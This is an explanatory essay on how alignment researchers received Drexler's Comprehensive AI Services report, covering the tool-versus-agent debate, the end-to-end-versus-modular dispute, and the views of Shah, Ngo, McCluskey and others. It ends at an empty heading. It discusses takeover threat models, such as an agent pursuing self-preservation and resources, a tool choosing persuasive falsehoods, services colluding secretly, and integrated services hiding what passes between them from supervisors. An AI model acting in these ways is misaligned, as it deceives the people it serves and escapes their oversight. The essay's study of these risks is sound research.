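# How AI alignment researchers received the Comprehensive AI Services report

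## What did the 2019 report claim, and what was it arguing against?

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model of how very capable artificial intelligence might develop and what form it might take. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, set it out in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a book-length technical report published in January 2019 by the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. Earlier writers had mostly pictured a superintelligence, meaning a system far better than people at almost all intellectual work, as a single artificial agent with its own goals. Drexler (2019) proposed that a large collection of separate AI services could have the same abilities. Each service would do a limited job for someone, and one of those jobs would be making new services.

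Much of the response came from researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend. Much of it appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a public forum on reasoning and artificial intelligence, in 2009. The team behind LessWrong opened the Alignment Forum, which carries more technical work, in 2018. Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, but only approved members can post there directly. Its posts also appear on LessWrong.

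A service, in Drexler's sense, delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's favourite example is machine translation, where the job ends once the text has been translated. Drexler wrote the report as a series of online documents, which circulated between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among people working on AI safety. Its forty sections overlap, its terms shift slightly between sections, and readers have to piece together the main argument from several places.

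### The superintelligent agent

The statistician I. J. Good observed in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could then design an even better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" might follow. Later writers, especially Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, used a model from decision theory to work out what such a machine would do.

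In that model an agent has a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. To choose among actions, the agent takes each outcome an action might lead to, multiplies its utility by its probability, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, and EU is the expected utility. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions will choose as though maximising some function of this kind. That theorem is part of the model's appeal, since a very intelligent system would presumably be consistent.

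The model gives reason for concern when combined with two theses from Bostrom (2012), *The superintelligent will*. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine need not have decent aims. The instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar instrumental goals, which are intermediate goals that help with almost anything else. As Drexler gives it, Bostrom's list of these goals is self-preservation, keeping one's present goals intact, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Drexler recalled an example from a conversation with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky around 1990. A machine whose only goal is to play the best possible game of chess could serve that goal by turning every resource within reach into chess-playing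 machinery.

### Tools and agents in 2012

People had raised doubts about this picture on LessWrong years before Drexler's report. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded to work on the problem. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* began by summarising the institute's argument in steps. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) vastly more intelligent than people might exist within 20 to 100 years. It would probably have a utility function and the power to reshape the world according to it, and nobody could stop it. The things people value are a tiny part of what a utility function could contain, so without great care the AGI would have the wrong one, and the outcome would be ruinous.

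Karnofsky thought this overlooked a kind of software he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, plans routes far better than a person can, but it only scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to follow it. He illustrated the difference between a tool and an agent with two short programs. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. The agent then carries out that action, whereas the tool reports the calculation to a person in a readable form. Programmers can choose to build a tool wherever they can separate calculating from acting, which Karnofsky believed was possible for nearly all existing software. He thought a generally intelligent tool could even help people work out how to build a safe agent.

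Yudkowsky had answered a similar idea earlier, and Karnofsky quotes his argument that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to search a vast space for good answers. Karnofsky found this vague. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft of the criticism and accepted that the institute had not yet written a clear response to the point about tools.

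Yudkowsky's full reply came later that year and concentrated on the harmless-looking step of reporting to the user. Some rule has to select what the program reports, and if it scores reports by the results of people acting on them, a persuasive falsehood may score better than the truth. If the program recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer, no human can check the claim by reading the sequence. Yudkowsky added that plenty of software acts without asking anyone. Cars adjust their own fuel mix and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because getting human approval isn't worth the delay and effort. (The essayist Gwern Branwen later built a longer argument on this economic point.) Yudkowsky did not rule out tools as the best design, but he held that judging their safety would take the same expertise as building a safe agent. He seems to have had the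 stronger argument here, because Karnofsky's definition separates reporting from acting without specifying how a program far cleverer than its user should choose what to report.

Drexler's services resemble Karnofsky's tools, but the resemblance isn't evidence of borrowing. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a London talk with the same title as the report, Drexler (2018) traced the ideas to discussions with Minsky around 1990, and in the report's preface Drexler admitted making little effort to assign credit. The proposals also differ. Karnofsky wanted to keep a general intelligence from acting. Drexler questioned whether general intelligence had to be inside one system, and was content for many of the services to be agents, such as self-driving cars, which plan and act in the world.

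### From research to comprehensive services

Drexler told the London audience that people began theorising about superintelligence when nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, so they abstracted from the only intelligent actors they knew, human beings. By 2018, people could instead look at actual AI systems, which came from research and development and performed tasks.

The report then reasons that if progress in AI allows developers to automate, piece by piece, every task that people do, it will also allow them to automate the parts of AI research that people still do. The reasoning is valid, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the premise, which Drexler adopted as a hypothesis and did not try to prove. He hardly needed to prove it to people who expect a superintelligent agent, since they already believe that machines can do all human intellectual work.

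AI research was already starting to be automated at the time. Researchers had used machine learning to find better designs for neural networks and better rules for training them. People still had to define what the programs searched through, and Drexler expected basic innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come". But partial automation already makes it faster to turn an idea into a working system, which helps with the next round of automation.

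The result is recursive technology improvement, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In Drexler's picture, this loop runs through a whole field of work, with different systems searching for network designs, devising benchmarks or laying out chips, rather than inside one machine that rewrites itself, as in the older picture. No system has to alter itself or understand the entire enterprise. Drexler thought the loop could run very fast without much supervision, because a new training method has no effect on the world until somebody builds an application with it. He thought supervision belonged with the application, where developers have to find out what people want anyway to make a good product.

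The translator shows how these parts fit together. One service develops translation systems by gathering texts, then training, testing and releasing each new version. The released version turns one string of characters into another and does not learn or change as it works. But understanding chemistry helps it translate a chemistry textbook, and understanding human motives helps it translate a novel, so the best possible translator might have superhuman knowledge of almost everything. Drexler pointed to a Google system whose knowledge had broadened while its task stayed the same. It handled twelve language pairs in a single network of 278 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), no more than the version for a single pair, and sentences with the same meaning produced similar patterns inside it whatever their language.

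Such a translator would have no use for instrumental goals. Its job ends with the text in front of it, so protecting itself or acquiring more computers would be wasted effort, which training for quality and efficiency tends to remove. Drexler used Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis to support this, arguing that if any level of intelligence can go with any goal, a superhuman level can go with a small, finite one. The argument is also compatible with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. A system that acts only once cannot contradict itself, so it trivially meets the theorem's consistency conditions, and meeting them does not imply that it has plans for the future of the world.

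The services can become comprehensive because one of them develops new services. Drexler defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire new abilities, and this service provides that ability. Suppose a client wants translations from a language that no existing system handles. One component interprets the request and asks about unclear points, another proposes a design, and others train the system, test it and monitor its performance in use. Each of these jobs is also bounded. Over time the collection can come to perform any task, although no single service in it can.

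Drexler called the case that such a collection would amount to one large agent "extraordinarily weak". Game theory offers no single correct way to add up the utilities of several agents, and a group of rational agents need not behave as if it maximised anything. People can also set the components against one another, with some proposing plans and others looking for faults in them. Secret cooperation becomes harder as the components grow in number and variety, and harder still if they keep no memory of earlier rounds and have little information about one another's circumstances. Somebody has to arrange these conditions, and Drexler argued that developers would, because the same conditions also produce better answers by providing several competing proposals and more than one critic.

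The last step of the argument concerns the incentive to build AGI agents, meaning unified and generally capable systems with long-term goals of their own. People expected such agents because self-improving AI might turn into them almost unavoidably, or because they might be too useful to forgo. Drexler argued that they are not inevitable if research can speed itself up without any self-modifying agent, and that they add little if a development service can supply whatever ability a client asks for. He also argued that a machine would have to be very good at developing AI before it could improve itself to superhuman breadth, and that its owners could use that skill in ordinary development first. On this account, self-modifying agents become less worth building as they become easier to build.

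### Description, prescription and what Drexler conceded

Drexler predicted that AI would continue to develop as a growing range of services, through increasingly automated research. He recommended that developers keep to this pattern on purpose, because separate components with known tasks are easier to test, compare and restrain. He considered it fortunate that the prediction and the recommendation agree, since people adopt safety measures more readily when the measures do not slow them down.

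They can still come apart. If developers turned out to prefer large unified systems, services might remain the safer design, but somebody would then have to pay for the safety in lost performance. The prediction might also come true with nobody heeding the recommendation, and the services would then be ready for use in building dangerous agents. (Drexler reviewed the prediction in 2023, after large language models had arrived.)

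The report concedes that AGI would likely arrive "unless actively prevented", because many people want to build it and advanced services would make it easier. Drexler wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he described AGI as a possible branch off the path of automated research. He hoped the branch would come late, when the world already had superintelligent help with security and with the control problem itself. His claim about incentives is only that agents would add little practical value. People might still build them out of curiosity or ambition, or by mistake.

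Drexler listed dangers from the services themselves, including bad actors with better means, disruption of jobs and privacy, and products that harm people while pleasing them, as addictive games already do. Linked services might also begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, which is partly why Drexler wanted research on agents to continue. He thought a system told to make money without limit would be an especially hard case. Faster research would also make the ordinary risks arrive sooner. Asked in London about the greatest threat of the next ten to twenty years, Drexler named instability, giving AI propaganda in elections and arms races between states as examples.

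### The Puerto Rico workshop

Drexler presented the model to other safety researchers on 3 January 2019, at a workshop on beneficial AGI that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, held in Puerto Rico. The programme in Gronlund (2019), in *Beneficial AGI 2019*, gave him fifteen minutes in a technical session, after speakers from DeepMind, OpenAI and Berkeley, in a group of talks on keeping people involved in the control of AI. No video of the workshop exists, but the slides do. They compress the argument into a chain of six questions and answers, from "Where do AI systems come from?" to comprehensive services, and carry the label "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". In them Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, also set the rival models side by side. The main contrasts were these:

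| Point of comparison | AGI agent | AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Typical form | A distinct agent | A network of services |
| How it judges actions | One utility function for everything | A separate objective for each task |
| Default goals | Resources and autonomy | Finishing the task |
| Effect of stronger optimisation | More power and generality | More focus and effectiveness |
| Source of recursive improvement | An agent that improves itself | Automated AI research |
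| Speed of takeoff | Abrupt and autonomous | Managed, possibly swift |

"Takeoff" in the last row means the period in which AI abilities climb from roughly human to far beyond. Drexler allowed that it might be quick under either model, so his dispute with Bostrom and Yudkowsky was mainly about whether the AI would have a long-term goal. The workshop's organisers had scheduled a debate on nearly that question for the same evening, "Will future AGI systems be optimizing a single long-term goal?" Rohin Shah, a Berkeley researcher, was one of the three debaters.

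## How did the first readers summarise and judge it?

People working on AI safety had been commenting on drafts of Drexler's report for two years before it came out in January 2019. Many others on LessWrong learned of the finished report through a short summary, and that August a popular blog introduced it to a wider public. Few of the readers who wrote about it accepted its forecast that AGI agents would add little once AI services existed. They more often valued it for separating great intelligence from the pursuit of goals in the world, which people had been used to thinking of together.

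### Before publication

In the acknowledgements of the Future of Humanity Institute report, Drexler thanks 48 people for their questions, ideas and criticisms. They include Rohin Shah, as well as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whose picture of superintelligence Drexler was trying to replace. He also thanks people who heard him speak at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, and at two research centres, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. The acknowledgements suggest that many of the people best placed to object had the chance to do so early, though they don't show that those people endorsed the report.

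In his London talk, Drexler passed on a remark by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, that people were assuming "superintelligence without common sense". Members of the London audience also raised objections that recurred after publication. One asked whether a system with both general learning and universal competence would be more useful than a system with only one of them, which might make agents attractive after all. Drexler found general learning methods quite plausible, but he could not make sense of training one system on everything at once, because organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots share no measure of success that could serve as the reward.

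*Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety* (Baumann, 2020) is the fullest record of how a reader responded to a draft at the time. Tobias Baumann, who writes about preventing suffering on a very large scale, wrote the summary in 2017 but posted it only on 21 May 2020, according to Baumann's website. Much of Drexler's argument was already in place in 2017, including the concession that people would develop AGI by default unless somebody actively prevented it.

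Baumann picked out the chapters he found most interesting, several of which concern the idea of intelligence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. Humans have both abilities, but an AI system can have one without the other. A developer can switch off a system's learning after training, and a system that is very good at learning may not be very good at anything else yet. Baumann also copied out a table contrasting evolved and engineered systems. An animal has to stay alive, act in the world and change through experience, while an engineered system may do these things but can work perfectly well without them. Drexler complained that people who imagine AI as a mind assume, without noticing, that machines have the same requirements as animals.

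Baumann thought these ideas had "some merit" and liked to see Drexler question key assumptions, but he thought the drafts should have conveyed far more uncertainty about AI. He was "fairly sceptical" that people would keep control of high-level strategy. Drexler had argued that machines would take over decisions where speed matters, but that strategy moves slowly enough for people to choose among excellent options prepared by AI. He also argued that the people in charge would have little reason to give up their authority. Baumann didn't explain his doubt, but one possible reason is that people who always take the option the machine rates highest are only formally in control.

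Other reactions appeared in public without any mention of Drexler. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing contributor to LessWrong, said after the report was published that three of his own posts had been partly replies to the draft. He had not cited it because it was circulating "semi-privately" and Drexler apparently did not want people to know that it existed, so a search for citations will miss some of its early influence. Drexler's preface, however, calls the same documents "widely-read". One of the posts, *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, discussed how AI might expose human weaknesses, for instance by changing people's circumstances faster than their judgement can adapt. Drexler had told Wei Dai that the two problems were "critically important", and Wei Dai was disappointed to find only three short paragraphs on such matters in the final text.

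### The summary most people read

Shah posted a summary on 8 January 2019, five days after the Puerto Rico workshop. It was probably the version most LessWrong readers saw, because it is only a few pages long, while the report is 210 pages and hard going. Shah had just finished the report for the third or fourth time, and later added that this was not a compliment, since he had reread it because he had "a lot of trouble understanding it". *How and why to read Drexler on AI* is a later essay by someone who had followed Drexler's writing on AI for more than a decade, and who loves the work but also finds it "tricky or frustrating".

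Shah concentrated on the early chapters. After talking to Drexler and reading earlier drafts, he thought those chapters contained the core of the model, while the later ones mostly answered particular objections or followed up particular implications. This focus made the argument much easier to grasp, but it left out most of Drexler's material on strategy and policy.

Shah's post addresses questions in the order a sceptical LessWrong reader might ask them: how AI research produces services, why a collection of them would count as general, whether such a collection would be just as dangerous as an AGI, and what happens when somebody builds an AGI anyway. Some of its illustrations are more useful than Drexler's. To explain why strong optimisation might narrow a system's behaviour, Shah notes that engineers who push hard for speed get a racing car and those who push for passenger capacity get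 a bus, but neither vehicle is good at everything.

Shah separated his own views from the summary by putting them in brackets under the words "My opinion". He gave only two, that Drexler had not dealt with systems that go on learning or planning while in use, and that a single system trained end to end would eventually outperform a set of services at most tasks. As a result, many people first read about the model alongside a leading objection to it, from a writer who clearly respected the report. That must have made it easier to accept Drexler's description of services while doubting his forecast.

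Shah's post drew 77 comments. One commenter thanked him on behalf of people "who don't want to read a 200 page document", and another, posting as ESRogs, was at first unsure whether the institute had meant to make the report public. The report attracted less attention in April, when OllieRodriguez (2019) posted a link to it with only the abstract on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. That post received nine points. The two posts aren't strictly comparable, since the audiences differed and the report was no longer new by April.

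Oliver Habryka, a LessWrong moderator, promoted Shah's post to the site's "curated" list of posts that the moderators particularly want people to read. He called the report one of the most interesting pieces of writing on AI alignment from the past year, and Shah's post the best summary and commentary available. He also disagreed "with large parts of it", though he acknowledged that researchers could judge its usefulness better than he could. Curation therefore shows that the moderators thought the report was worth discussing, but not that they agreed with it.

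A commenter elsewhere in the thread similarly thought the report gave a concrete form to intuitions that many people already relied on. The commenter thought those intuitions were a poor guide to AGI, but believed that discussion had improved now that people could examine them. Someone else welcomed the challenge to the idea of a single unified agent, then pointed out that many other futures were possible, such as computer emulations of human brains. Shah replied that services seemed more likely than any one alternative, because the model extends existing trends and most of the others need something new. He did not think services were more likely than all the alternatives combined.

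Even careful readers had trouble establishing what Drexler meant. Wei Dai doubted that the world would have time to prepare before somebody assembled an agent, and asked Shah whether he understood why Drexler thought it would. "I doubt I will ever be able to confidently answer yes to that question," Shah replied. Shah counted a system that draws up long-term plans as a service because it would finish in bounded time with bounded resources. Peter McCluskey, a blogger who joined the thread, thought Drexler would consider a request such as "cure cancer" too broad to be safe. After rereading the report, McCluskey decided that Drexler did envisage powerful planning services, but with access limited to senior decision-makers. The definition of a service limits the system's time and resources, but does not by itself limit how ambitious its plans can be. The report should have settled the point,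 since both readings are fair.

Drexler answered some of this by email, and Shah posted extracts with his permission. Drexler thought people expected agents to be more flexible and efficient because they imagined an agent as a sealed box and forgot how much machinery it would have to contain. He also thought many in the field had come to see powerful optimisation as the problem, when it usually constrains what a system does. Shah kept his objection about performance, but the exchange led him to split the disagreement into two questions. The first was whether future systems would be modular and transparent or integrated and opaque. The second was whether integrated systems would pursue long-term goals. Shah disagreed with Drexler on the first and was much less sure that they disagreed on the second. A reader could therefore reject Drexler's forecast of modular systems and still share his doubt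 that AI systems would single-mindedly pursue long-term goals.

### A way of buying time

The other early responses followed soon after, according to the reading list that Pablo (2022) edited for the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, posted criticisms on 12 January, mainly about whether services could compete with a unified AGI. McCluskey's review came out on 30 January and a post by the economist Robin Hanson on 14 February.

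McCluskey (2019), in *Drexler on AI Risk*, began with three points Drexler did not dispute: an intelligence explosion might come fairly soon and fairly suddenly, it is hard to give an AI human values reliably, and a machine that improved itself in the way Bostrom and Yudkowsky described would be very dangerous. McCluskey therefore read the report as proposing a partial measure. Services would make it less likely that the first AGI to cross some threshold could conquer the world. They would also keep AI open to human correction for somewhat longer, and delay the need for a permanent solution until people had more intelligence to help find one. Given Drexler's concession about AGI, this reading fits the report better than the more hopeful one that services make the control problem disappear.

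McCluskey also noticed a parallel with Drexler's earlier career. Drexler first described nanotechnology, the construction of things atom by atom, in terms of tiny machines that copy themselves. After people began to worry about "grey goo", a mass of such machines multiplying out of control, he recommended nanofactories instead. No single machine in a nanofactory can reproduce itself, but the factories can still help to make better factories. In McCluskey's account, the 2019 report similarly removes the "self-" from recursive self-improvement, because the improvement continues but is carried out by a collection of separate services.

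The parallel may show where the idea came from, but it is weak evidence that the idea is true. McCluskey recognised this, and added that Yudkowsky's opposing view seemed to follow a pattern from science fiction. He also saw a difference between the two cases. Nanotechnology developers had good reason to prefer factories, which were safer and had few disadvantages, but nobody knew whether AI developers would lose something by avoiding agents.

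McCluskey applied the model to the search for a cancer cure. Somebody who told an AI to cure cancer might get a solution that patients would hate, such as having their minds uploaded to a computer. Drexler wanted people, with plenty of help from AI, to break the job into narrower goals and check each one. McCluskey guessed that the checking might add a delay of anywhere from hours to months compared with leaving the job to an agent. He thought most people would accept that delay, but found the example "close enough to be unsettling", because a slightly more urgent case might tempt someone to use an agent.

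Drexler's picture requires fairly responsible organisations to develop comprehensive services well before anyone else has AI of equal power. McCluskey found this plausible but thought it was among the weakest parts of the analysis. The report's last chapter adds to the difficulty. It compares the computing power that particular AI programs needed with the share of the brain that people might use for similar jobs, and concludes that a machine performing a thousand trillion operations a second probably equals or exceeds the brain's raw capacity. Supercomputers that fast already existed. McCluskey reasoned that if hardware was not the obstacle, a wider range of groups might be able to build powerful AI, including some with less to lose than Google.

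McCluskey nonetheless found practical uses for the model. If developers ever had to give their systems broad, open-ended goals to stay competitive, that would be a clear warning that the safer path was failing. The model might also make ordinary AI researchers less hostile to safety work, because it did not treat their research as dangerous. Although he was among the more sympathetic early reviewers, McCluskey ended only "around 50% confident" that services, combined with a normal degree of vigilance, would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe from AI. He called the report a good starting point that somebody needed to turn into "something more rigorous".

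### Obvious afterwards

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander reviewed the report on 27 August on his blog *Slate Star Codex*, which had many readers outside AI safety, and the review drew 254 comments. Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, complained that the field had become more technical and less interesting since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, and he was glad to read a report with a very different picture of the future. He summarised it with the question "what if future AI looks a lot like current AI, but better?" He argued that evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, whereas engineers built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines, and he saw no more reason to combine translation and strategy in one artificial mind than to combine those machines.

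Alexander's review was very readable, but it got an important part of the report wrong. He wrote that services would not improve themselves and that human researchers would still have to apply the results of AI research. Automating the whole process would be a "weird idiosyncratic project" that nobody would choose first. Drexler had argued nearly the opposite. He kept self-modification out of individual services, but made automated AI research central to his model. Someone who knew the report only from the review would have thought it much less radical than it is, with no intelligence explosion.

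One of the three puzzles Alexander was left with concerned jobs such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, which offer few past examples to learn from and seem to need common sense from across human experience. Drexler accepted that such work might need systems that had a broad picture of the world and could learn as they worked, but maintained that these would still be services. Alexander wasn't sure Drexler was right.

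He also asked whether services are easier to train than agents. Developers might teach an AI to handle a complicated world by having it practise in simulated ones, much as the program AlphaGo practised Go against itself. This training would have something in common with human evolution and might produce humanlike drives, which developers might not notice or might not mind. His last puzzle concerned how people direct their own thinking towards their goals, for example by choosing what to pay attention to, which books to read and whose advice to seek. AI had so far managed without much of this, but a system that chose what to find out might at some point outperform one that did not. These two puzzles are harder for Drexler than the one about common sense, because they suggest that training, or the way a system thinks, could produce an agent even if nobody had asked for one.

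Alexander said that Drexler's thesis now seemed "kind of common sense", and it bothered him that he had thought of none of it when he read Bostrom. He asked his readers where it had come up before. They pointed to Hanson, who had long expected many AIs instead of one, and to the old debate about tool AI. Alexander concluded that these two together made up most of the thesis, "minus some polish". He suspected that he had never combined them, or had found the arguments too abstract when he knew of fewer real AI systems.

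That reaction would have pleased Drexler, whose afterword says that he meant the central ideas to be obvious once somebody had pointed them out and that, judging by their reception among AI researchers, he had largely succeeded. A few years earlier, he had told Alexander that the reception was mixed. The two statements may refer to different people, since the afterword speaks of AI researchers in general and much of the resistance came from those who worked on safety. Alexander found the services picture natural but did not have "much of a conclusion either way" on whether services or agents were more likely. People he had sent the post to told him that they still thought Bostrom was right.

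Readers continued the argument about agents in the comments. Said Achmiz, a regular in these discussions, objected that LessWrong had been debating tools and agents since 2012 and that any review should address that debate. Another complaint was that services were merely the old idea of an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. A commenter called Dacyn replied that Bostrom's oracle is an agent that people have to confine, whereas a service is meant not to be an agent and so needs no confinement.

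Another commenter described a case in which that distinction would not be very reassuring. Suppose a system forecasts the climate and learns from its errors. It predicts ten degrees of warming, people take countermeasures, and the forecast turns out wrong. Next time it accounts for their response and predicts five degrees. People do enough to prevent five, the other five arrive, and the forecast is perfect. The system only turns data into predictions, yet training it for accuracy has worked against the people who use it. Others answered that the operators should have specified whether the forecast included human reactions, and that real-world feedback is too slow and unclear for a system to learn this behaviour quickly. Those are reasonable replies to this example, but they don't settle what happens with services that get faster and clearer feedback, such as trading programs.

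David Krueger, who was researching the matter for a doctorate, thought developers had more control over this than the commenters supposed, and could build systems that would not try to influence the world. He still considered unintended agency an extremely important possibility, though only hypothetical at that point. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo found no major new ideas in the report but plenty of minor ones, and valued it for gathering the best available case for tools, previously scattered across blog posts, in one place. He still agreed with Bostrom that agents were more likely and more dangerous than tools, and so deserved more of the field's attention.

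## Would one integrated system outperform many modular services?

Shah's objection about performance became the main technical dispute over Drexler's report. If one large system trained as a whole does a job better than a set of services, companies have a reason to build the large system even where services would be safer. Drexler's forecast depends on services being roughly as good. Shah expected them to fall behind eventually, based on the recent history of machine learning.

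### The case for training everything together

Suppose a company wants a car that drives itself. It could train one program to find objects in camera images, another to predict how the objects will move and a third to choose a path, with engineers deciding what each program passes to the next. Or it could use end-to-end training, in which a single network takes in the images and outputs steering commands. When the steering is wrong, backpropagation traces the error back through the network and adjusts every part that contributed to it. The early parts of the network learn to pick out whatever helps with steering, including details no engineer would have listed.

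Shah observed that computer vision and language processing had both improved greatly when researchers switched to this method, and that robotics seemed to be going the same way. He agreed that services would come first, because structured systems need less computing power and people can build them sooner, but he thought they would later fall behind. He said many other people had made the same argument to Drexler.

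In a chapter on this question, Drexler accepted that end-to-end training had produced startling advances, and that it tends to produce black boxes whose parts have no jobs that an outsider can identify. If the method could easily produce very broad abilities, advanced AI might have no separate parts for engineers to train and test. He doubted that it could, because a general system has no single goal to train towards. Training one would require inputs, outputs and measures of success that suited conversation, driving and AI research at once. At the time, researchers were struggling to get systems to transfer what they had learned even between similar games.

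He also thought that separate components could perform better. Children chasing balls are rare on roads but common in playgrounds, so a system trained only on driving might misjudge them, while one that drew on a general model of human behaviour would be less likely to. The example shows why a driving system needs broad experience, but not that the experience has to come from a separate component, since developers could also add playground videos to a single network's training data.

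### The email exchange

Hanson quoted Shah's and McCluskey's doubts in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, and answered them from the economics of firms. Drexler's reply, in emails to Shah, was about how AI systems work. He again complained that people imagine an agent as a sealed box, and argued that people building services could use whatever mechanism lets an agent combine its skills. Services could exchange vectors, the lists of numbers that networks use to represent meaning. Developers could jointly tune services that often worked together, and a kind of map of possible tasks could match each new job to suitable services.

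Drexler thought the success of end-to-end training had misled people because the systems involved were so narrow. The components of a narrow system form a chain, each feeding the next, so it makes sense to train them together. A broad collection of skills would form many chains side by side, and he expected few direct links between skills such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics, ancient Greek and traffic planning. He believed this followed from the tasks themselves, not from the limits of human minds. If he was right, training all of them together would gain very little.

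Shah put his objection more carefully in his reply. He wrote that, for any particular task, an integrated and opaque system would outperform a transparent collection of services, given enough computing power, data and model size. He limited this claim to performance at the task, and agreed that a structured system would cope better with situations unlike those in its training. Besides the record of machine learning, he cited academics who work across several fields and make contributions that more experienced specialists could not, which suggests that ways of solving problems carry over between fields. He also pointed out that people's instinctive understanding of one another is far better than anything psychologists have written down. Shah suspected that people break large jobs into parts because their brains are too small to do otherwise.

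These examples are suggestive, but they don't settle much. An academic who applies an idea from physics to biology shows that the two fields are connected, but that connection might be one of only a few. Shah thought the links looked sparse because of human limitations, but admitted that he didn't know how to argue for this further. One commenter proposed taking two networks trained for different jobs, such as playing *Mario* and translating Greek, connecting their inner layers, and training them to see how strong the connections became. If the processing for one job was useful for the other, backpropagation should strengthen the connections. This experiment would provide the right kind of evidence, but a weak connection between *Mario* and Greek would reveal little about chemistry and physics.

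### What integration does to the safety case

Shah also answered that he expected services to become more opaque as people integrated them more closely. This weakens Drexler's position more than Shah's first answer does, because it concerns the reason for wanting services at all.

In the report, Drexler allowed that the inner workings of each service might be impossible to understand, and relied on controlling its inputs and outputs. Developers could limit the information a service receives, restart it from a saved copy so that it retains nothing, or test it separately before using it in a larger system. Suppose a planning service sends a question to a chemistry service in plain English. A supervisor can read the question and confirm that it doesn't reveal what the answer is for. If the two services have trained together and exchange thousands of numbers, the supervisor can no longer tell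 what information passes between them. Shah concluded that malicious behaviour would be harder to notice, and that the safety advantages Drexler had identified would no longer apply.

Drexler argued that services could be as well integrated as an agent if they exchanged vectors and were tuned jointly. These methods also make the boundaries between services hard to inspect, so it is much harder for him to claim that the same design would both perform well and let people see what passes between services.

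Another commenter asked why anyone had to choose between the two designs, and gave the example of a language model that supplies text classifiers, a keyboard's autocorrect and a translator. Each service sends its errors back to the language model, which improves the representation they all share. The services keep their separate jobs, but parts of the collection train end to end. The commenter saw a range of designs between fully separate services and a single network, and conjectured that a collection trained entirely end to end would be equivalent to some agent maximising a utility function.

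Shah broadly agreed, and said he rarely meant to draw a strict line between the two. He again worried about opacity, because the shared representation in the example would become more specialised to the services using it and harder for people to interpret. The term "modular" usually covers both parts with distinct jobs and readable signals between them, but the example shows that a system can have distinct parts whose signals are unreadable.

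### Ngo's dilemma

Richard Ngo came to similar conclusions before he had read Shah's summary. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he accepted that services could replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before any single system was superhuman at nearly everything. For example, a program might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to take over most of their work, without understanding the law as they do. Ngo summed up his doubts about the period after that as a dilemma. The more powerful each service is, the harder it is to ensure its safety, but weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

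A service that could run an entire drug-development programme would leave few services to combine, but it would need to know so much and plan so far ahead that calling it a service would offer little reassurance. Developers could instead divide the work among a hundred narrow, harmless services, but something would then have to know enough about chemistry, medicine and business to direct them.

Ngo expected modular services to have trouble mainly because many tasks do not divide neatly. He gave the example of writing his own post, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind most of the time. That impression came from conversations and reading, drew on a wide range of background knowledge and kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how several services would share the work of understanding such an idea, or how one service would pass its understanding to another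 that wrote essays.

Drexler could reply that writing an essay is a bounded task, and that one service with very broad knowledge, like his translator, could do all of it. That is fair, but it makes the service more powerful to avoid the problem of dividing the work, and a more powerful service leads back to the other half of the dilemma.

Ngo objected to modules only if people had to specify, or even understand, what each one does and how it communicates with the rest. He thought that requirement would be "very uncompetitive", because people don't know how the best cognitive structures work, and representations that networks learned were already outperforming those that people designed. But Drexler's model needs the requirement. Without it, Ngo pointed out, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service, and the combination would be unsafe in all the usual ways.

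Even if tasks did divide neatly, Ngo thought there would be pressure to merge services. People use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services also needed similar faculties, building those once, in a single system, would be more efficient. It would be better still if that system could learn new tasks as quickly as people do, since nobody would have to keep retraining it. Ngo wrote that such a system would be the sort of AGI that people had been worrying about, rather than a service.

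The report's chapter on learning from pooled experience contains a partial answer to the point about retraining. Drexler noted that self-driving cars learn collectively rather than as individuals. If *N* cars send what they encounter to a central developer, they collect a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time one car would need, and each car bears 1/*N* of the cost of training. The developer can also test the improved software before sending it out. With a million cars, slow and expensive learning is not a serious disadvantage, because each lesson has to be learned only once. The advantage of pooling disappears for a job that comes up only once, because *N* is then 1. Fast learning matters most for unusual problems, which are also the hardest to have a service ready for.

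Ngo imagined that the services would be combined by an overseer trained to assign work to them. It would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to follow complicated plans over long periods. He guessed that Drexler would want to build the overseer out of bounded services too, in which case they would disagree about how well that arrangement could compete. A commenter who defended Drexler's model agreed that this was the right reply and that everything depended on how far tasks can be decomposed.

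### A moving frontier

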